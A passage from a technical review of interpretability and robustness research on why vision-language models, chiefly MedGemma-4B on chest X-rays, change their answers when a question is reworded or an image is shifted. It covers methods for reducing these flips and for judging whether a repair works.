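They concluded that formal clinical wording activates the feature, and that the feature makes the model less likely to answer "yes". They then checked whether the feature only detects the word "evidence". Its activation was 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" and 68 for "Any evidence of X here?", so the word alone does not explain the high activation. A second pair, "Is cardiomegaly present?" (312) and "Big heart?" (23), is less informative because every word changes along with the formality.

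Undoing the feature's change recovered 44.8% of the margin on average (95% confidence interval 40.1% to 49.5%) and restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases (15%). Recovery was above one half in 62 cases and below one quarter in 43. The feature had changed by an average of 82 units in the low-recovery cases, compared with 241 in the high-recovery cases, so something else probably caused the low-recovery flips.

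At least 39 cases stayed flipped even though more than half of the margin came back. This can happen only if the model favoured its answer to the reworded question more strongly than it had favoured its original answer.

As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan applied the same patch to 158 pairs that had not flipped, and the margin moved by only 0.03 logits on average. This control is weak because the formula subtracts almost nothing if the feature barely changed, and increases and decreases can cancel in an average. A better control would subtract a vector of the same length in a random direction in the flipped cases.

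### Switching the feature off

Clamping removes the feature from every question by subtracting its full strength times its direction, whether or not the feature would have caused a flip. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this on 4,407 questions from MIMIC-CXR and 3,812 from PadChest.

| Intervention | MIMIC-CXR: any flip | MIMIC-CXR: accuracy | PadChest: any flip | PadChest: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
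| None | 15.6% | 78.2% | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Feature 3818 off | 10.8% | 76.9% | 33.8% | 67.6% |
| Control feature off | 15.4% | 78.1% | 42.2% | 69.0% |

The control feature for MIMIC-CXR is about as strong on average as feature 3818 (289 against 302) but doesn't predict flips. Switching it off made no significant difference, so not just any change to the vector produces the improvement.

On MIMIC-CXR, clamping feature 3818 reduced the number of questions with a flip by about 212 and the number of correct answers by about 57. The lost accuracy might matter more than its size suggests. If the feature makes the model reluctant to say "yes", removing it should cause more false alarms, which Sadanandan and Behzadan did not measure. The drop in flips did not come from ignoring the X-ray. After clamping, the model kept its answer on a blank image slightly less often (63.1%, down from 66.4%) and changed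 its answer slightly more often when given another patient's X-ray (32.4%, up from 30.8%).

The PadChest result is the more convincing of the two, because FlipBank came from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset MedGemma had trained on. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists 231,483 examples from MIMIC-CXR in the training data but does not list PadChest.

### Most flips remain

After clamping, the share of questions with a flip was still 69% of its original level on MIMIC-CXR and 80% on PadChest. Other features are also involved. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that each of the five features with the largest changes could reduce flips by 18% to 31%, with feature 3818 at the top of that range.

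The 44.8% figure probably overestimates recovery for flips in general. Sadanandan and Behzadan picked the feature because it changed a lot in these 158 flips, then measured its effect on the same 158. Picking the feature on half of the cases and testing it on the other half would avoid this problem. The clamping results are less affected because FlipBank can make up only a small part of the questions tested.

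The evidence for layer 17 is also weaker than it looks. In a comparison of seven layers, feature 3818 predicted flips best at layer 17, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 at layer 10 and 0.59 at layer 25. But each layer has its own SAE with its own numbering, so feature 3818 at layer 10 would normally be unrelated to feature 3818 at layer 17. The paper does not explain how the features were matched across layers.

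*Mechanistically Guided LoRA*, a companion paper by Sadanandan and Behzadan, reports patching for only one flip. The model favoured "yes" by a margin of 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" but "no" by 0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?" Feature 3818 rose from 0 to 268 with the rewording. Undoing that rise put "yes" ahead by 2.0, which recovered 28% of the difference between the two margins. This was enough to restore the answer because "no" had led by so little.

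Ten control features gave an average recovery of 8% in the same test. This is odd, because the researchers chose features that had barely changed, so subtracting their changes should have had almost no effect. Something else in the procedure may have moved the margin, in which case feature 3818's own contribution could be closer to 20%.

*PSF-Med* reports that patching reversed 23 of 158 flips, and the companion paper reports that 23 of 158 ordinary test questions flipped before fine-tuning. The two sets of 158 are supposed to be different, so the matching figures are worth checking against the data.

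### What the feature responds to

The two papers give different interpretations of feature 3818. In the companion paper, "Does this show pneumothorax?" activates the feature at 296, although *PSF-Med* reports 0 to 50 for that wording. "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" does not activate it, even though the wording is formal. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore conclude in the companion paper that the feature separates questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out.

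Their own examples fit neither explanation. "Is there pleural effusion?" asks about presence and gives a strength of zero. "Is there evidence of pulmonary nodules?" is formal, asks about presence, and also gives zero, while the casual "Can you see any lumps in the lungs?" gives 185. The companion paper's prompt grid used a single image and four prompts of each type, so the strength may depend on the finding or the image as well as the wording.

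The clamping result still holds despite this uncertainty, because it depends on the feature's effect, not its name. But the uncertainty means nobody can yet predict from the wording alone which questions the feature will affect.

### An autoencoder from a different model

*PSF-Med* wrongly states that MedGemma-4B and the SAE are both based on Gemma 2. Google built MedGemma on Gemma 3, as the *MedGemma Technical Report* states. The SAE, which the appendix of *PSF-Med* names as Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, was also made for Gemma 3. The "2" in its name refers to the second release of Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind announced in *Gemma Scope 2* in December 2025. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore seem to have used the right SAE but described it incorrectly.

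However, McDougall and colleagues trained that SAE on Gemma 3's vectors, first from text and then from chat conversations. MedGemma is a retrained version of Gemma 3, and its further training included many medical images, so the SAE may not describe it well.

The companion paper tests this by running 100 medical and 100 general prompts through MedGemma and measuring how well the SAE reconstructs the model's vectors. The SAE explained 99.7% of the variance on both sets. This is good evidence of a close match on text, but the test seems to have used only text, while the flips involve X-rays.

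An SAE with a high score can also make an important error. If the direction that separates "yes" from "no" accounted for only 0.1% of the variance, an SAE could lose it completely and still score above 99.7%. McDougall and colleagues point out that this kind of score doesn't measure how errors affect the model's output, and that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than SAEs for base models but were far less useful for detecting AI-written text.

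A more relevant test would run MedGemma on inputs that include the X-rays, replace its vectors with their reconstructions, and count how many answers change. The patching and clamping experiments depend less on how well the reconstructions match the vectors, because they change MedGemma itself along a known direction and measure the effect. A poor match would mainly make it harder to interpret that direction, or hide other features that also cause flips.

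### Where other models settle on an answer

Other causal studies look for whole components instead of single features. Lietzow and colleagues used 469 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. For each picture, they asked what colour the object was in the picture, then what colour it usually is. The picture stayed the same, so any difference between the runs came from the question. The answer should change here because the two questions have different right answers, but the same method would work for a reworded question.

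Lietzow and colleagues patched each attention head at the last token in five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, and found that 2.5% to 4.8% of heads had unusually large effects. They then ablated the heads that helped restore an answer, between 8 and 24 in each model. This switched 68% to 96% of answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers about the picture. They conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and rely on a few heads to use general knowledge instead.

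The difference partly depends on how the researchers chose the heads. When they found the heads by changing the picture instead of the question, ablating those heads changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. All the main tests used only cases that the model had originally answered correctly under both questions.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also finds that a handful of attention heads account for nearly the whole effect, and that the heads used to locate an object are largely different from those used to classify it. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* traces failures to combine text and images to the middle-to-late layers of models that generate text.

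In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) changed the picture and kept the question the same. They copied vectors from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one, and used 100 examples like this for each of nine models. The table shows the share of answers that switched from the colour in the picture to the usual colour.

| Vectors replaced at one layer | Answers switched |
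|---|---|
| All tokens | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

The first row's result is close to guaranteed, because replacing every token recreates the yellow-banana run from that layer onward. The second and third rows are more informative because they show that, at the tested layer, the colour information that decides the answer was still almost entirely in the image tokens.

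Lietzow and colleagues got large effects from the last token alone, but mainly in the second half of the network, after information has reached that token. Their two runs also differed in the question. These details may explain why their result seems to conflict with the one above.

The kind of change therefore suggests where to patch first. After a two-pixel shift, an investigator can start with the image tokens in the early layers, for example by restoring only those that cover the second butterfly. After a rewording, patching the image tokens often has no effect, because in many VLMs the picture comes before the question and each token can use only earlier tokens. The image vectors are then the same for both wordings. The two questions may also differ in length, so the last token is the easiest one to match.

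### Instructions to robots

A changed answer can also be a changed movement. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. They sampled 10,000 moments from recordings of ten household tasks and altered the instructions in five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym
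- replacing a word with a more general one
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that isn't in the scene
- deleting the instruction

They then patched the part of each model that generates movements, one layer at a time. The output is a movement rather than a choice between words, so they used the error between the predicted and recorded movements instead of the margin.

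Patching every layer takes many runs, so Wulff and Cangelosi first used a cheaper estimate called attribution patching. It multiplies the difference between the two saved vectors by the gradient of the error M:

estimated effect = (a_original − a_altered) · ∇M

This estimate needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass to cover all layers. It uses the same straight-line approximation as the Jacobian method, so it can fail when the network curves between the two inputs. On the layers where full patching was also run, the estimate matched the results closely for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, it predicted a large positive effect where the real one was negative. Investigators should therefore check a sample of layers with full patching before trusting the estimate.

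In GR00T N1.7, where the estimate is reliable, reversing a direction had the largest effect in the early layers. The reversal barely changed the overall pattern of similarities among the model's internal vectors, which is further evidence that a small internal movement can matter a lot. Naming an absent object makes the task impossible, yet it had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which changes nothing important. The model may be inferring the task from the scene instead of the instruction, which would be easy with only ten tasks, all seen in fine-tuning.

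Wulff and Cangelosi compared every movement with the recording for the original instruction, so a robot that correctly turned right when told "right" would count as having a large error. The experiment therefore shows that directions affect the movement, but not whether the robot follows them.

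## Reducing sensitivity without making the model ignore the image

A useful fix has to reduce answer flips without making the model less accurate or less reliant on the image. Anti-aliasing and crop selection can reduce flips caused by shifting the image, and switching off feature 3818 removes some flips caused by rewording the question. Other fixes are less specific to one cause: they change the question, combine several answers, adjust the model's weights, or withhold the answer.

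### Rewriting the question in a standard form

A program can rewrite each question before the model receives it. In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan used a dictionary of 14 findings and their synonyms to turn questions into "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" For example, "Big heart?" became "Is cardiomegaly present in this chest radiograph?" This needs very little computation and no access to the model's weights.

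On MIMIC-CXR, the share of questions with any flip fell from 15.6% to 12.4%, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.6%. Image reliance barely changed, with the model keeping its answer on a blank image for 65.9% of questions, compared with 66.4% before. Combining the standard wording with the removal of feature 3818 lowered flips to 9.2% and accuracy to 76.1%.

With random sampling off, the model should give the same answer to two wordings that the program converts to the same sentence, so the remaining flips must come from wordings the program failed to unify. The program left 12% of questions unchanged because they matched nothing in its dictionary. If it missed 12% of wordings at random, about 47% of questions with four paraphrases would have at least one missed wording (1 − 0.88⁵, counting the original). A better dictionary might therefore remove many more flips.

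Rewriting questions into a standard form can change their meaning unnoticed. If "Is there a large effusion?" became "Is pleural effusion present?", the answer for a small effusion would change from "no" to "yes". Any bias in the standard wording would also affect every question. In PSF-Med, "Is X present?" strongly activated feature 3818, which seems to make the model less likely to answer "yes". If every question used that form, the model could consistently miss findings, so it's worth comparing the accuracy of several standard forms before choosing one.

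### Voting and averaging

A system can instead ask several versions of a question and return the most common answer. Another option is to average the probabilities at each token, as Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, do:

p̄(v) = (1/N) Σ p_i(v), summed over the N versions

Voting and averaging can give different answers. If three versions give "yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, the majority vote is "yes", but the average is 0.38, so averaging gives "no".

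Voting helps only when most versions get the right answer. If each of five versions had an independent 90% chance of being right, the majority would be right 99% of the time. If each had a 40% chance, the majority would be right only 32% of the time, even though its answers would look steadier than the individual ones.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, tested voting with Claude 4.5 Haiku on six benchmarks, using 400 questions from each. Voting over answers to reworded questions raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for voting over repeated answers to the original question. On MMMU, which includes images, accuracy was 66.1% with one call, 68.1% with reworded questions, 67.6% with slightly altered images and 65.1% with both changes, but these differences amount to only a few questions. On a multilingual benchmark,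 rewording raised accuracy by 2.75 points for Haiku but only 0.25 for the larger Opus. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend starting with four rewordings, which takes one call to write them and four to answer them.

These are gains in accuracy. Answers may still flip after voting, because two people who word a question differently may get different sets of paraphrases and therefore different majority answers.

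Kaya and colleagues used voting to raise a small VLM's average score across nine benchmarks from 43.8 to 47.9, while roughly doubling the running time. Nearly half of that gain came from two benchmarks on which the original model scored zero, which suggests that the method worked partly by fixing the format of the answers.

Zheng and Kurban (2026), in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, tested for this problem. Their method takes several long, reasoned answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adds short answers about altered versions of the image, and votes over them all. On TextVQA, this raised accuracy from 54.4% with the long answers alone to 86.2%. But adding the same number of short answers about the unaltered image gave 87.6%, so the gain came from the short answers and not from altering the image. A fair test of voting therefore needs a control with the same number of model calls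 and the same answer format.

### Adapting the model to one question

Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (2026), adjust the model's weights for each question. The model answers K versions of the question, and the method then takes a few training steps to bring the answers together. It minimises

L = α L_agree + β L_label

For the first term, the method averages each answer's logits over its tokens and turns the result into probabilities p_k. With CE for cross-entropy, the term is

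L_agree = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ [CE(p_i, p_j) + CE(p_j, p_i)], summed over all pairs i < j

For the second term, the method groups answers with similar spelling and takes the most frequent answer in the largest group as the label ŷ. It then trains every version toward that label:

L_label = (1/K) Σ CE(ŷ, p_k), summed over the K versions

The best weights were α = 0.5 and β = 1. The number of steps is either fixed at two or chosen for each question by keeping the step at which the answers agree most.

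Cross-entropy rewards confidence as well as agreement. Two versions that both give "yes" a probability of 0.5 agree perfectly, but their cross-entropy is 0.69. If both give it 0.99, the cross-entropy falls to 0.06. High confidence after adaptation therefore results partly from the training and is weak evidence that the answer is right.

The table gives results for Qwen2-VL on MM-R3, in percent, with the number of steps chosen per question. In the "separate versions" column, the model adapted to one set of rewordings or restyled images and was tested on another.

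| Test | Consistency before | After, same versions | After, separate versions | Accuracy before → after, same versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question reworded | 65.8 | 93.6 | 81.1 | 66.7 → 72.1 |
| Image restyled | 61.7 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 21.1 → 22.6 |
| Object masked | 34.6 | 99.5 | – | 29.1 → 30.4 |

On masked objects, the model became almost perfectly consistent but still got about 70% of the answers wrong. The method also works better on some models than on others. For Idefics2, consistency under rewording rose only from 64.5% to 66.0%.

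The separate versions give the fairer estimate, which for rewording is a gain of about 15 points instead of 28. Choosing the number of steps for each question also looks better than it is, because it picks the step with the highest agreement and then uses that same agreement as the test result. With separate versions, always using two steps gave higher consistency than choosing per question in all six comparisons.

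Most of the effect comes from the consensus label. In an ablation on LLaVA-Next, the agreement term alone raised consistency under rewording from 52.3% to 52.9%, the label term alone raised it to 85.6%, and the two together raised it to 90.2%. The method is close to voting, but it requires access to the model's weights and several forward and backward passes per question. The main results don't include a plain vote, which would score 100% for consistency if the system returned the majority answer to every version. Unlike a vote, the adapted model can also answer new wordings. On unaltered questions from OKVQA, adaptation raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 54.1% to 58.6% but lowered LLaVA-1.5's from 55.1% to 54.0%.

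A wrong majority does more damage when the weight changes carry over to later questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training rewards the popular wrong answer, making it more frequent and increasing its majority in the next vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case on competition mathematics, where a small language model's answers to the same question came to agree almost completely while its accuracy fell to zero. Kaya and colleagues, who also adapt a model to its own consensus, restore the original weights before each new question so that an error on one can't spread to the next.

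### Why training for agreement alone collapses

Training on pairs of questions that should get the same answer costs more at the start but adds almost nothing to the cost of each later answer. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA*, Sadanandan and Behzadan first trained MedGemma-4B only to reduce disagreement. If p and p′ are its "yes" and "no" probabilities for a question and its paraphrase, the loss is

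L_consistency = ½ [D(p‖p′) + D(p′‖p)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss is zero whenever p and p′ are equal. A model that reads every X-ray correctly can achieve this, but so can a model that always gives "yes" the same probability. The right answer doesn't appear in the formula, so nothing in the loss favours the first model. The second is probably easier to reach, since it only has to discard the differences between inputs. MedGemma did collapse in this way. Within one pass through the training data it was answering "yes" to every question, and its accuracy had dropped to chance.

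Sadanandan and Behzadan then added a penalty for wrong answers. With y as the right answer, the combined loss is

L = L_consistency + λ [−ln p(y) − ln p′(y)]

and they set λ to 1. The table shows how the two terms treat three imaginary models when half of the right answers are "yes".

| Model's output for both wordings | Disagreement term | Average accuracy term |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" with probability 0.99, always | 0 | 4.62 |
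| "Yes" with probability 0.5, always | 0 | 1.39 |
| Right answer with probability 0.9 | 0 | 0.21 |

The accuracy term rules out the constant answer, but it doesn't require the model to use the image. If the wording of a question hints at the right answer, a model can make both terms small using only the text.

### Results and the choice of layers

Sadanandan and Behzadan trained the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices. They put these matrices in layers 15 to 19 of the language model, around the layer where they had found feature 3818, and left the vision encoder unchanged. They trained on 500 pairs of questions with known answers, and the new matrices were 0.1% of the model's size.

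On 158 test questions from MIMIC-CXR, the number of answers that flipped fell from 23 to 7 (14.6% to 4.4%). The average change in the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, or three fewer correct answers. On 250 PadChest questions with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8%. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%, which could be chance in a set of that size.

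Training earlier layers steadied the logits more than training later ones. On 355 validation questions, the change in the logit difference fell from 1.87 to 0.26 after training layers 0 to 10, to 0.38 after training layers 15 to 19, and to 0.70 after training layers 25 to 33. All three versions eliminated flips on those questions. So the layer where a feature causes flips isn't necessarily the best layer to train.

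The study didn't measure how much the model relied on the image. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) later hid one patch of each X-ray at a time and measured the effect on the answer's margin. The share of the total effect that fell inside the radiologist's box was 14.8% for the original model, 14.7% after training five layers and 18.0% after training all 34. Training therefore reduced flips with little or no improvement in where the model gets its evidence. This share doesn't measure how much the image matters overall, because a model that hardly responds to the image can still have a high share inside the box.

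Consistency training can work without collapsing. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) reports substantial gains from supplementing supervised training with a reward for matching answers to logically equivalent questions. To keep the model relying on the image, Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest rewarding consistency only when the answer differs from the one the model gives without the image. They haven't tested this rule, and it would withhold the reward from a correct answer whenever the model's guess from the text is also right. Training on similar images that need different answers to the same question seems safer, because a model can't get both right from the question alone.

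### Declining to answer when versions disagree

A system can also ask several versions of a question and answer only if a set share of the responses agree. On NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stable answers were more often right, but fewer than half of its answers stayed the same under every change. This method takes several calls per question and leaves some questions unanswered. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) sets a good example by fixing its thresholds before the main tests and reporting coverage, the share of cases decided, beside every result.

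A model's answer can be correct even when it disagrees with the model's answer to the image alone. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested a rule that withholds an answer when a model's response to an image with a document differs from its response to the image alone. When the document was correct and the image was heavily blurred, four models answered only 46–51% of the questions under this rule. Their accuracy on those questions was 92–97%, no better than the 95–97% they scored by answering everything. The blurred image caused the disagreement, so the rule withheld mostly correct answers.

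Answering only when all paraphrases get the same answer also lets consistent errors through. The effect of this rule can be estimated from the Sadanandan and Behzadan study that sorted answers into four classes. After consistency training on all 34 layers, MedGemma-4B gave the same answer to every paraphrase for 656 of 861 PadChest questions. Answering only those would give 76% coverage, but only 44% of the answers would be right, compared with 41.5% for the whole set. The training had removed most of the disagreement that the rule uses to filter out errors.

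Asking the model to decline questions it can't answer is not an easy substitute. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) measured what share of models' refusals were justified and what share of unanswerable spatial questions they refused. No model scored above 55% on both measures.

### Judging a repair

A fair test compares the model before and after the repair on the same inputs, none of which were used to train it or choose its settings.

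1. Set aside new images, questions and rewordings. Include a second dataset from another source, because gains on familiar material may come from learning the answer format, as *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) warns.
2. Measure the flip rate on both datasets, using the same definition each time.
3. Measure accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no".
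4. Measure image reliance, preferably with pairs of images that need different answers. Removing the image can mislead. *See, Think, Use* (2026) found that a grey image changed most answers about altered objects, although the answers rarely followed the alteration itself.
5. Accept the repair only if flips fall while accuracy and image reliance hold up on both datasets.

The table shows the results of this check for MedGemma-4B. The flip rates and accuracies come from PSF-Med, and the flip rates are calculated over individual paraphrases. The last row comes from the four-class study and covers all answers to its 98 MIMIC-CXR questions, whether consistent or not.

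| Measure | Original | Five layers trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR flip rate | 6.7% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR accuracy | 88.3% | 89.9% | 84.3% |
| PadChest flip rate | 13.1% | 7.5% | 10.3% |
| PadChest accuracy | 59.0% | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| Same answer without the image | 55% | 65% | 81% |

Training all layers gives the lowest flip rate on MIMIC-CXR, the source of the training data, but accuracy on PadChest drops by 19 points. The model also relies less on the image. It keeps 81% of its answers when the image is removed, while a model that read every image correctly would be expected to keep about half.

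Training five layers passes the tests for flips and accuracy, but a shift toward answering "yes" might explain much of the large accuracy gain on PadChest. In the four-class study, 81% of the PadChest questions had the answer "yes". If the share in PSF-Med is similar, a model could score about 81% by always answering "yes", close to the 82.1% reached after training. On the balanced PadChest set, training the same five layers raised accuracy by only 3 points. The change in image reliance, from 55% to 65% of answers kept, amounts to ten questions and could be chance. A larger balanced set, with pairs of X-rays that need different answers, would show whether the accuracy gain and the change in image reliance are real.
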